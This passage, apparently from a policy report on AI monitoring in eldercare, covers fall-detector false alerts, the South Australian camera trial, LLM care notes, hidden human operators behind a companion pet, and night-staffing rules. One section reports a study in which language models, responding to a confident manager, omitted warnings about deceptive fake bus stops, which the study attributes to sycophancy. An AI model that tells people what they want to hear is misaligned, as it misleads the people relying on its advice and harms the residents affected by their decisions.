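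Companions are even less likely to qualify as products. Under the draft, comfort is not a safety function. The draft does cover AI whose malfunction endangers health, including through psychological trauma that significantly affects someone's ability to carry out ordinary tasks. A companion that gave the wrong medication reminder might meet that description. But a companion such as a talking lamp would probably still fail the other condition, which is needing an outside assessment.

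Annex III may make some of these systems high-risk because of what they do. It lists emotion recognition from biometric data, which could include a companion that infers sadness from the sound of someone's voice. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that the draft also treats a system as high-risk if it captures how patients walk and sorts them into early or advanced stages of disease. A camera system that estimated the stage of Irene's dementia from her walk would be a strong candidate for that classification, while the same camera used only to detect falls might not be.

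The draft guidelines don't specify types of device, a lawyer notes in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. It could remove much of the doubt by adding a bedroom fall detector and a talking companion to its examples.

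### The South Australian camera trial

From March 2021 to March 2022, the state health department, SA Health, trialled AI cameras at two sites it ran: Northgate House, a specialist residential mental health service, and the aged care service of Mount Pleasant District Hospital. People had hoped the cameras would make residents safer and ease staff workloads, according to National Seniors Australia's *Aged care CCTV trial ‘failures’ reported*.

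The original plan included more human checking than the trial did. An early announcement in Aged Care Guide, *CCTV cameras trialled in South Australian aged care facilities*, promised that a reviewer could watch footage within seconds of an event and that clinical experts would monitor it around the clock. But a member of the Parliament of South Australia (2022) said that the first supplier, Care Protect, withdrew because it feared for its intellectual property, and that a trial meant for at least five homes had shrunk to two.

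The system that SA Health eventually tested had cameras and microphones in common areas and, with consent, in bedrooms. According to InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*, 41 of the 57 residents or their guardians agreed to have the bedroom devices on. The software monitored video and audio for falls, people needing assistance, calls for help and screams. When it detected one, it sent a text message to an off-site monitoring centre, where an operator contacted the care staff. Alalouff's *AI video surveillance care home trial produced too many false alarms* reports that the operators did not view any footage. They therefore had no means of recognising a false alert before passing it on.

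The consultancy PwC, which evaluated the trial for SA Health, counted more than 12,000 alerts that nobody verified as true events. The two sites together averaged about 33 a day, while SA Health and the homes had expected ten, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*. A high percentage came from staff crouching. Carers often drop to one knee to help someone in a chair, and the software classified this as a fall. In October 2021 the team introduced a "sit fall" alert that recognised crouching, and false alerts rose sharply.

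Many other things in a care home caused problems for the system. It mistook a coat over a chair for a person, and ordinary noise set off the microphones. A worker's body could block the camera's view of the resident she was helping. The supplier made the microphones less sensitive, added cameras to cover blind spots, patched the software and sent people to act out the movements the system was supposed to learn.

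These changes helped, but the system still missed most events. It detected less than 2% of actual events between July and December 2021, and 22% between January and March 2022, its best period.

False alerts overwhelmed staff in the early months, and by the final months staff could no longer respond to every alert. At least once, they did not respond to an alert for a real fall. PwC described alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore or delay answering alerts after many false ones. A worker who leaves a resident half-dressed to answer a thirtieth false alert is also neglecting someone, though the term makes ignoring alerts sound like a failing in the staff.

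PwC found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse. It qualified its conclusions because it had not reviewed the technology's capability and thought the pilot might have been too short to adapt it to a care home. The false alerts generally did not trouble residents, and some found the extra visits comforting. The Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial*, a minister's written answer, puts the final cost at A$839,564, against a budget of A$785,000. After the evaluation, the equipment was left in place but switched off.

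Software that recognises people and postures has improved since 2021, so a new system would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Better software alone would not fix the human oversight, because operators at the centre had time but no pictures, and staff in the homes had to go and look to see what had happened.

### SafelyYou's results and what differed

The SafelyYou study took place earlier, in 2017 and 2018, and had much better results. Bayen and colleagues followed the 66 residents, whose average age was 87, through three periods. For the first two months the cameras recorded falls, but staff did not regularly see the recordings. For the next four months staff received videos of the falls once a week. In the last four months they also got a phone call as soon as the software detected a fall.

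| | Recording only | Weekly videos | Phone alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for staff (minutes) | 35.3 | 15.9 | 7.0 |
| Median wait for staff (minutes) | 7.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Average time on the floor (minutes) | 43.2 | 22.9 | 13.6 |
| Median time on the floor (minutes) | 23.3 | 11.5 | 9.3 |

Residents lay on the floor for more than an hour after eight of 26 falls at the start, and after none of 141 in the last period. This is a benefit because almost none of these residents could get up alone, and hours on the floor can cause dehydration, pressure sores and kidney failure.

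More than two thirds of the drop in the average wait came during the weekly videos, before anyone had received an alert, so the drop cannot all be attributed to the alerts. The median wait was slightly longer once the alerts began. Reviewing the videos may have led staff to check on frequent fallers more often, and staff also knew that a camera was timing them. The alerts seem to have shortened the very long waits, which raise an average but hardly affect a median.

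The study had no comparison group, and its starting figures come from only 26 falls. Full timings existed for 253 of the 436 falls that staff recorded, partly because the cameras covered only bedrooms and the Wi-Fi had gaps. The waiting times exclude any falls that the software missed. SafelyYou employees co-wrote the paper. It does not give the number of false alerts, which would be the most useful figure for a comparison with South Australia.

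The projects still differed in some clear ways. SafelyYou's software was meant to detect one kind of event, a person on the floor, in bedrooms where residents were usually alone. The South Australian system monitored for four kinds, by sight and sound, in both busy and quiet rooms. SafelyYou's staff could open the video of a fall in a computer application, and they had practiced with recordings for months before the phone calls began. The Californian residents also fell often, about eight times a year each, so a larger share of any alerts would have been real.

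The choice of software matters less if a care home has not prepared for it. Cornwall Council's *Sensor based falls prevention technology pilot* describes seven English care homes that each tried one of four products in 2024. Televisions and radios set off some of the systems, and false alerts and missed falls eroded trust. Staff were more confident where training coincided with installation and the supplier responded quickly to problems. Falls were already declining across the county's care homes, and the evaluators concluded that the technology's direct effect was modest at best. Usually only one worker from each home gave an opinion, so the lessons about training are plausible but not firmly established.

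### Why most alerts are false

A detector can catch nearly every fall even if almost all of its alerts are false. Suppose 40 residents have a total of 60 falls a year, and the software detects 95% of them but also raises 20 false alerts a day. That is slightly fewer false alerts per resident than the South Australian homes had.

The detector catches 95% of the 60 falls a year, which gives 57 true alerts, but it also produces 20 false alerts a day, or 7,300 a year. Only 0.8% of all alerts are real, so a worker who answers every one will find a fallen resident about once in 129 visits. The advertised 95% is the chance that a fall triggers an alert, but the worker needs to know the chance that an alert means a fall, which depends mostly on how rare falls are.

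Catching every fall would barely change this share, since it would add only three true alerts a year. The share would be a little higher if residents fell more often. Bayen and colleagues cite an average of 4.1 falls a year for nursing home residents with dementia. At that rate the home would have 164 falls a year, but still only about 2% of its alerts would be real.

Cutting false alerts tenfold makes far more difference. With two a day instead of 20, the home has 730 false alerts a year, and the share of alerts that are real rises to 7.2%, or about one in 14. That is still a poor record, but staff can tolerate two needless walks a day but not 20. To make half the alerts real, the supplier would have to reduce the false ones to about one a week.

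The calculation should also include how tired staff respond to alerts. If workers leave one alert in ten unanswered and cannot tell which are real, they will miss about six of the 57 detected falls, twice as many as the software misses. A less sensitive detector may therefore protect residents better if staff answer more of its alerts. Suppose one product detects 95% of falls but raises so many alerts that staff answer only 70% of them, and so respond to 40 falls a year. Another detects only 80% but raises so few alerts that staff answer 95% of them, and so respond to 46. A home that compared only detection rates would buy the first product, and its staff would miss more falls.

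Showing workers an image with each alert can partly make up for software that raises false alerts. A worker who glances at a blurred image and sees a colleague kneeling by the bed can dismiss the alert in seconds. But she also ends up looking into a bedroom 20 times a day, usually when nothing is wrong.

### Checking what a language model writes

A worker who reaches the bedroom can see whether someone is on the floor, but errors in a language model's writing are harder to spot.

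Koeszegi (2026) reports on an Austrian study of a prototype that records conversations between care workers and residents and uses a language model to turn them into care notes. Over 15 months, 24 workers and 19 residents in nursing homes helped design it. The team tested it on four staged conversations and then on 40 real ones. Every summary contained information useful for the residents' records, but the summaries also included inaccurate or irrelevant material, and the model sometimes drew incorrect inferences. Because this result combines inaccurate and irrelevant material, it does not give an error rate. Still, the errors mean that somebody who was in the room should read each note before it enters the record.

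Automation bias can defeat human approval before action. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. How far this carries over to social care is uncertain. But the radiologists had the image in front of them, while a care worker who checks a note at the end of her shift has only her memory of the conversation, which the note may well alter.

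Approving notes one at a time does not replace later review, because some faults are visible only when someone compares many summaries. In 2025, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested language models on the case notes of 617 people receiving adult social care, swapping the sex of the person and comparing the summaries. One model, Google's Gemma, described men's needs in more serious terms than women's. Even a careful worker checking a single summary of a woman's notes might find every sentence defensible and miss the pattern.

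Managers also ask language models for advice, and how they ask can change the answer. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, questioned four models about fake bus stops in dementia care. The five prompts began with a neutral question and ended with an experienced ward manager who had her team's support, cited good reports from other homes, and wanted help introducing one. Each model answered each prompt five times, which produced 100 answers. Each answer earned a point for each of seven things, such as mentioning the deception, asking for an assessment of the individual resident, suggesting honest alternatives first, and warning against using the bus stop to save staff time. The average scores out of seven were:

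| Prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Nurse asks for pros and cons | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Nurse has heard it works | 6.4 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Nurse asks for a recommendation | 6.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Manager asks for help | 4.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Kolb attributes the decline to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give people the answer they appear to want. The scores fit that explanation, but the last prompt both gave the speaker more authority and asked for help with a plan instead of an opinion about one. When the nurse asked for a recommendation, every model scored within 0.6 points of its result on the neutral question. So part of the decline may have occurred because the models were simply helping with the plan as asked. Having someone with the manager's credentials ask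 the neutral question would separate the two explanations.

Another weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked all the answers, including its own, and no human raters checked the marks. A model may favour answers written in its own style, although Claude gave itself the lowest score of the four on the neutral question. The test also covered only one topic, and the companies have since released newer models.

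Even if the request was partly the cause, the manager in the last prompt got a plan that left out most of the warnings. She should not treat the model's help as a second opinion in favour of the bus stop. It would take her a few minutes to ask a neutral question first, or to have a colleague who opposes the idea ask the model about it.

### When checking the agent means watching the person

A companion's conversations are private, so anyone who reviews them learns about the user as well as the machine. *Ethical Issues Raised by the Introduction of Artificial Companions to Older Adults* (Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case. The American company care.coach sold a tablet that showed a cartoon dog or cat for about $400 a month. The pet chatted with users, reminded them about medicines and told them "I love you". Technicians in Latin America and the Philippines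 watched each user through the tablet's camera and typed the pet's words, which a synthetic voice spoke. The technicians worked in shifts around the clock and read a summary of earlier events before starting. The user saw the same pet throughout.

This worked well as oversight because a technician could notice a fall or a neglectful home care aide, and could understand a muddled request better than the software of the time. Two staff members at a health organisation that used the pet praised it warmly. One user complained that it was "like a nagging wife" but chose to keep it when the staff offered to take it away.

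Many users probably did not know about the technicians. The pet introduced itself as an avatar "powered by a team of professionals", and the tablet had a sticker about audio and video streaming for monitoring. The developer told Portacolone that the vagueness was "slightly on purpose" and that the company partly let caregivers decide how to explain the service. One of the two staff members said they avoided telling anxious people that the device was watching them all day, because that would make them more anxious. A widower who had worked in technology grew very close to his avatar dog, Pony. Reportedly, nobody had told him about the technicians, and his daughter wondered whether she was tricking him.

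Users could put the pet to sleep and see it sleeping on the screen, but the tablet could still switch on its sensors from time to time to check on them. A person who wanted to be alone would reasonably have thought the monitoring had stopped.

Portacolone and colleagues drew on a public seminar, interviews with those two staff members and press coverage, so the case shows what the service allowed rather than what most users experienced. They concluded that the ethical problems outweighed the benefits. They want companies to explain who watches users, when and how, and to give users a real way to stop the monitoring. They also want companies to screen and supervise the technicians, who could otherwise get users to reveal financial secrets over months of friendly conversation.

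Today a language model could write Pony's lines without a technician seeing the widower. That would give him more privacy, but it would also remove the person who noticed when something was wrong. If the company then hired people to check the transcripts for dangerous advice, strangers would again have access to his conversations.

Companies can reduce this exposure, though every method leaves something unchecked. They can test each update on actors or simulated users before release. This would catch a companion that interrupts slow speakers, but it might not catch one that upsets Irene by mentioning her sister. They can use software to screen real conversations and show a reviewer only the suspicious passages, but somebody then has to check the passages it didn't flag. Keeping only the companion's half of the conversation protects privacy less than it seems to, because "I'm sorry your daughter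 shouted at you" reveals most of what Irene said.

Who reviews Irene's conversations matters as much as how much they read. Her daughter knows her well enough to spot a bad answer, but is also the person Irene is most likely to have complained about. A trained reviewer who works for neither the family nor the maker would be better for routine checks, and the daughter should be called in only when Irene may be in danger. Irene could choose this reviewer while she still has capacity, and agree to have a fixed number of conversations reviewed each month. When she tells the lamp to sleep, its microphone and camera should be off.

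## Staff shortages and the time left for oversight

A trained reviewer for Irene's conversations would be another hire, and eldercare already struggles to fill its jobs. Japan will need about 2.72 million care workers in 2040, some 570,000 more than it had in 2022, according to the Digital Agency's *Field Productivity Dashboard*. Japan Labor Issues (2025) cites a survey in which around 70% of Japanese care facilities reported a chronic staff shortage.

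American figures are less specific. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), a rule from the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, cites a projected national shortage of 295,800 nurses, a figure that includes nurses in hospitals and clinics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 765,800 openings a year for home health and personal care aides between 2024 and 2034, many of them to replace workers who leave. In England, Skills for Care, which collects workforce data for the government, counted 111,000 vacant posts in adult social care in 2024/25, about 7% of the total. This count includes posts caring for younger disabled adults.

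### Assisting a worker, replacing a task, replacing a person

Some technology helps workers but leaves them in charge of the task. Carers at a retirement home in Beijing used to spend nearly 30% of their time filling in paper records. They now enter the records on handheld devices, which made them 40% more efficient, according to *AI智能设备重构养老机构照护体系* (李保金, 2026).

Other technology replaces a task. 静岡市's *介護現場DX推進事業 業務報告資料*, a report from the Japanese city of Shizuoka, describes night staff who made hourly rounds and sometimes woke residents by leaning close to check their breathing. With bed sensors, they made rounds every two hours, except for residents who were dying, feverish, restless or likely to fall, whom they still checked hourly.

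Night rounds can also lead to falls. The report *介護テクノロジー等による生産性向上の取組に関する調査及び効果測定事業 報告書* (2026) from Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) describes a home where staff visited 45 rooms every two to three hours at night. Some residents noticed them coming, got up and fell. The home installed AI cameras, but these mostly revealed falls that had already happened, so it planned to add devices that detect when a resident starts to get up.

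Technology replaces a required person when the rules let a home run a shift with fewer staff because it has a device. The same bed sensor can assist a carer who uses it to decide whom to visit first, replace a task if the home drops a round of checks, or replace a person if the home cuts a carer's shift.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a care home that automates a task uses the freed staff time for other care or pays for fewer hours. 李保金 reports that the Tongle care home in the Chinese city of Huzhou replaced its manual night patrols with connected sensors and saves about 100,000 yuan a year, but gives no figures for falls or response times. Dropping a patrol saves money only if the home then pays for less work, so Tongle's residents probably have fewer paid staff hours at night than before.

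### The case for automation and the reply to it

The argument for automation is that homes cannot find enough workers, machines free some of the existing workers' time, and those workers spend it with residents, which improves care. Japan's 2026 health white paper follows this reasoning, according to 福祉新聞's *介護・障害福祉の生産性向上が重要 厚労白書で2040年を展望* (2026). It describes the shortage as especially serious in eldercare and looks to AI and other technology to raise productivity. For disability services, it predicts that less paperwork will let staff concentrate on talking with people and helping them make decisions.

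Staff have to answer an AI system's alerts, notice its mistakes and stop it when needed. A care home that buys the system because it is short of workers is also short of people to do this. As the shortage gets worse, the home checks the system less even though it relies on it more.

Both sides accept that workers are scarce, but low pay is a large part of the reason. Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen, according to Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues in *Robots and labor in the service sector* (2026). Homes can't easily offer more, because the state sets their prices. About 40% of Japanese providers in a 2025 survey were making a loss, according to 福祉新聞's *介護報酬改定で処遇改善の必要性明記 厚労省が基本的視点案を発表* (2026). But the state can raise those prices, and the health ministry says the 2027 price revision needs to improve pay. A manager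 may be right that she cannot find workers, but the shortage is partly a result of the government's own decision about what to pay.

Supporters and critics of automation can both accept that machines sometimes free time, but they disagree about what happens to it. Supporters assume that staff will keep this time and could use some of it for oversight. Critics expect the employer to take it away by cutting a shift or leaving a vacancy open. In the Beijing home, labour costs fell by 15%, which suggests that the employer kept part of the saving. The National Council on Aging's *A New Era of Care* (2026), an American report on home care, suggests for many tasks that AI lets workers give more attention to clients, but acknowledges that there are very few rigorous, independent evaluations of the products.

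### One night with two carers

An invented night shift shows how little slack there may be. Two carers work ten hours each, so they have 1,200 minutes between them, not counting breaks. Planned care, such as turning residents and changing pads, takes 1,020 minutes. The monitoring system raises 25 alerts, and each takes six minutes to answer, including the walk and a written note. The time left over is:

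1,200 − 1,020 − (25 × 6) = 30 minutes

The two carers have just enough time for oversight, with half an hour to spare for reading the system's log or sitting with someone who is frightened. If one calls in sick, the other has 600 minutes for 1,020 minutes of planned care. She is 420 minutes short before the first alert, and every alert she answers takes more time from a resident's planned care.

Even with both carers present, the calculation is too optimistic because alerts can arrive when both are busy. Planned care occupies each carer for 85% of the night. If their busy periods are independent, both are busy 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), so about 18 of the 25 alerts arrive while both are already helping someone. For each of these alerts, one carer must interrupt that care or respond later.

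The system may also save time by replacing rounds. Suppose rounds make up 240 of the planned minutes and the home cuts them by a third. In its *介護ロボット等による生産性向上の取組に関する効果測定事業 報告書* (2025), 厚生労働省 estimated a cut of this size in the time that rehabilitation homes with full sensor coverage spend on rounds and walking. The two carers would save 80 minutes and spend 150 on alerts. The system would save more time than it used only if there were 13 or fewer alerts a night. A home might reasonably want it anyway, to find falls sooner, but should then budget for it as a safety measure that needs staff.

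### What happened in Japanese care homes

Eggleston and colleagues used a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes to test whether robots reduce employment. About 26% of the homes had at least one robot, broadly defined, most often a monitoring system (14.9%) or a device that helps carers lift residents (7.7%). Only 2.8% had communication robots.

Simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because homes that struggle to hire may be more likely to buy robots. The researchers therefore used differences in subsidies between Japan's prefectures (regional governments), which typically paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen. Some prefectures planned to subsidise no robots in 2017, and one planned to subsidise more than one per home. Homes in prefectures with generous subsidies were more likely to have robots for a reason unrelated to their own staffing, so the researchers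 estimated the effect of robots from this variation alone. This method, called instrumental variables, works only if the subsidy plans affected staffing solely through robots. That is plausible, because prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, but it is not proven.

On this estimate, having robots made managers about 26 percentage points less likely to report a problem keeping staff, which roughly a third of all the homes reported. Robots also led homes to employ an estimated 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. The whole increase was in staff on flexible contracts, many of them part-time, and the number of regular staff did not change significantly. The survey did not record hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would appear to have added staff.

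The direction of these results is more believable than their size. In the simple comparison, homes with robots had only 3% to 8% more staff and were not clearly better at keeping them. Eggleston and colleagues think the comparison shows so little benefit because homes with hiring problems bought more robots. They interpret their estimate for flexible care workers as a doubling, but it is in logarithms and strictly implies almost a tripling, which is a large effect for a few bed sensors and lifting aids.

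The data also predate language-model companions and Japan's 2021 relaxation of night staffing rules. The study is good evidence that robots don't automatically destroy care jobs, but it can't show what homes do once the rules let them replace a night worker with sensors.

For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright observed how staff spent their time at a care home in Kanagawa Prefecture that tried a lifting machine, the robotic seal PARO and a humanoid robot called Pepper. Carers gave up on the lifting machine within days because wheeling it between rooms took too long. Pepper led exercise sessions, but a carer had to stand next to it and copy its movements so that residents would join in. Staff also had to keep watch over PARO, because one resident kept trying to pull off its fur and another refused to eat or go to bed without it. Wright concluded that looking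 after the robots took time that carers had spent talking with residents.

Wright studied one home and three older machines, so we can't tell from his account how common the problem is. His findings are compatible with the survey results, since a home can employ more people and still give them more robot-related work. The extra work might be one reason homes with robots had more staff. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that robots need maintenance, have technical faults and require staff to help residents use them.

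The ministry's time studies fall between the survey and the ethnography. Between fiscal 2020 and 2024, staff in 152 homes recorded their work before and after the homes added monitoring devices. The combined time for rounds and direct care did not fall in 30% of the homes, or in 43% of the 30 homes that added the most devices. This isn't necessarily a failure, because homes may have spent the time saved on rounds helping residents. In the latest round of trials, scheduled visits to rooms fell from an average of 7.3 a night to 4.0, while pad checks rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Some staff said they visited more often because they could see in real time what a resident was doing.

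Homes with more staff seem to provide better care. *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality* analysed surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese homes from 2020, 2022 and 2024. Homes with more direct-care staff per resident had fewer pressure ulcers, which carers prevent partly by turning people who cannot turn themselves. Staffing had no significant link with the use of restraints. These are associations, and well-run homes may both hire more people and prevent more ulcers. Eggleston and colleagues cite another study, also correlational, in which homes with robots had fewer ulcers and used restraints less. Neither result supports replacing staff with robots, because when a bed sensor detects that a resident has lain still for hours, a carer still has to turn them over.

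### Rules that let sensors stand in for staff

Japanese care homes must normally have at least one nurse or care worker for every three residents who need care. In December 2021 the operator SOMPO Care proposed to a government panel that homes with advanced technology be allowed fewer staff, according to 内閣府's *高齢者施設における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化に関する検討状況* (2023). Since 2024, private care homes that meet certain conditions have needed only 0.9 workers for every three residents.

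厚生労働省's *介護現場の生産性向上の推進（改定の方向性）* (2023) records that some members of the ministry's advisory panel wanted to go further at night. It also records a comment that accidents would come along with the benefits and that checks should continue.

厚生労働省's *「厚生労働大臣が定める夜勤を行う職員の勤務条件に関する基準」のテクノロジーを導入する場合の夜間の人員配置基準における留意点について* (2021) had already loosened night staffing rules for some homes. A later change, described in *介護老人保健施設等における見守り機器等を導入した場合の夜間における人員配置基準の緩和*, lets rehabilitation homes for older people average 1.6 night staff instead of two if every resident has a sensor and all night staff have intercoms or similar devices. At least one carer must always be on duty, so one could be alone for four hours of a ten-hour night.

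In the hypothetical night shift, 1.6 carers would have 960 minutes in total, less than the planned care alone would take. To answer 25 alerts as well, the home would have to cut planned care by 210 minutes, or about a fifth. Only a quarter of the 152 homes in the time studies cut rounds and direct care by more than a fifth.

#### The pilot results

The ministry also tested how many residents one night worker could look after in nursing homes with a sensor at every bed. Across eight homes, the average was 27% more than usual, but the three homes tested in fiscal 2023 averaged 61% more and the five tested in 2024 only 6% more. In one of those five, the worker could look after a quarter fewer residents than before.

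Six of the eight homes also had a back-up worker who stepped in when calls overlapped, for between 39 and 224 minutes a night. The calculation counts those minutes as work the main carer could have done at another time in the shift, but a resident who is climbing out of bed needs help immediately.

Results were worse in small group homes for people with dementia. Eight homes tried to reduce night cover for two units from two working carers to the equivalent of 1.6 by giving staff longer breaks while both stayed on duty. Only one succeeded. Its staff spent 160 minutes per ten-hour shift on rounds and direct care, down from 218, and 173 minutes at the second check. They also rated residents as more cheerful. But there was concern that one carer could not cope if several residents woke together, or reach another floor quickly enough to prevent a fall.

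In the other seven homes, monitoring and direct care took longer than before, partly because residents had become less able. A home for people with dementia should expect this decline. If it sets night staffing by what residents can do in spring, it may be short of staff by autumn even if the sensors work perfectly.

#### Conditions and their gaps

Japan requires evidence before a private home moves to the lower ratio. 厚生労働省's *「指定居宅サービス等の事業の人員、設備及び運営に関する基準」等における生産性向上に先進的に取り組む特定施設等に係る人員配置基準の留意点について* (2024) requires a sensor in every room, a way for all carers on duty to talk to each other, and software for care records. The home must try the new arrangement for at least three months at normal staffing, with the surplus workers waiting in the building. It must then show that carers spend a larger share of their time on direct care, that working hours have fallen, and that measures of residents'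 well-being and staff stress have not worsened. The home must also check its equipment daily and have emergency staff who can arrive within about 30 minutes. A committee that includes care workers must meet at least every three months, and the home must repeat the measurements every year.

These conditions address the third step of the automation argument, but they measure it badly. Suppose carers work 1,000 hours a month and spend 60% of them, or 600 hours, on direct care. If the home cuts the total to 900 hours and the share rises to 65%, it meets the test for direct care even though residents now get only 585 hours. The trial is also easier than the arrangement it permits, because help is in the building during the trial but may be half an hour away afterwards.

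The conditions affect consent too. The home must explain the sensor to the resident or family and obtain agreement, and it may switch the sensor off if they wish. If Leonard lived in such a home, he or Paul could refuse. But a manager whose staffing depends on sensors in every room has a strong reason to persuade them to agree, and with fewer carers on duty, the home would find it harder to offer Leonard visits instead.

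#### Minimum hours in the United States and Australia

In 2024 CMS required American nursing homes to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides. It also required a registered nurse to be on site at all times. Two federal district courts struck down these requirements, and in July 2025 Congress barred their enforcement until 30 September 2034. CMS then repealed them, effective 2 February 2026. The restored federal rule requires a registered nurse for only eight consecutive hours a day.

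CMS argued that a uniform staffing minimum ignored local labour supply and residents' needs, and could force rural and tribal homes to close. Closure seriously harms residents whose next nearest home is hours away. But without a federal minimum, an American home can replace a night carer with a sensor if state law allows it, and it doesn't have to collect the evidence that Japan requires.

Australia has kept a numerical target, which since October 2024 has been a sector-wide average of 215 minutes of care per resident per day, including 44 from a registered nurse. The repealed American standard was similar, at 209 minutes. Only time from nurses and personal care workers counts toward the Australian target. Allied health professionals complain that homes have cut physiotherapy to pay for the minutes that count, and some providers object that the target measures time instead of quality.

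The target does support the third step of the automation argument. Sensors do not count towards the required minutes, so a home that saves time with them must still employ people for the same number of minutes. But because the target is a daily average, it does not guarantee a second carer at three in the morning, when a resident with dementia may be out of bed.

### Keeping someone free to respond

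An alert budget is the largest number of alerts that a shift can answer without cutting planned care. In the invented night shift, two carers have 180 minutes to spare and can answer 30 six-minute alerts. A lone carer has a budget of zero, so the manager knows before the night starts that the system needs another person. The system should not suppress the thirty-first alert, because it may be a real fall. If the home repeatedly exceeds its budget, the supplier should have to reduce false alerts or the home should add staff. Both cost money, and reducing false alerts by making the detector less sensitive will cause it to miss some falls.

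A regulator or public payer could also require homes to have a named responder on every shift. This would be expensive, and if it applied to every device, it could keep fall detectors out of short-staffed homes where residents who fall now lie on the floor until morning. A better rule would let homes add sensors freely but require proof of adequate staffing before they cut rounds or workers. Adequacy should be judged by minutes of direct care per resident, and homes for people with dementia should reassess it whenever residents' needs change noticeably.

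Homes can also use the time that technology frees to oversee it. At one home in the newest Japanese trials, sensors reduced night rounds, but staff had little other work they could do at that hour. 厚生労働省 reports that the home planned to use the time to analyse accidents and near misses. A home that cuts its night shift as soon as rounds decrease loses this opportunity.

Several homes could share a remote operator who looks at a blurred image for each alert. Suppose she takes two minutes per alert and passes one in five on to the carers. They then answer five alerts in each home instead of 25, which saves 120 minutes per home. Since she works 600 minutes, the arrangement saves staff time overall only if she covers more than five homes. With ten homes, she would spend 500 minutes looking at 250 images and save the carers 1,200 minutes.

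Remote monitoring would reduce residents' privacy because a stranger would see into bedrooms 250 times a night, and residents or their surrogates would have to agree to this separately. It can reduce needless walks, but it can't make up for an absent carer because the operator can't lift anyone off the floor.

Systems could limit what they do when nobody can respond. If no one accepts an alert within three minutes, the software can call the next person on a list. If no responder has signed in for the shift, it can notify the manager that nobody is covering the alerts, so that staff resume their rounds. A fall detector should keep running in the meantime, since someone may still see its alert.

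An AI companion should stop doing anything that relies on a person who is not available. If nobody at Irene's agency can act when she misses a dose, the medication reminder is no substitute for the morning visit it replaced, and the agency should send a worker. The companion can keep chatting with her, but it should not tell her that help is coming until somebody has agreed to come.

Such limits would mean more calls to people who are off duty. They would also create a record of every shift without a responder, which some managers would not want. A manager could avoid that record by signing in a carer who already has a full night's work, so an inspector should compare the sign-ins with the rota and the planned care for that night.
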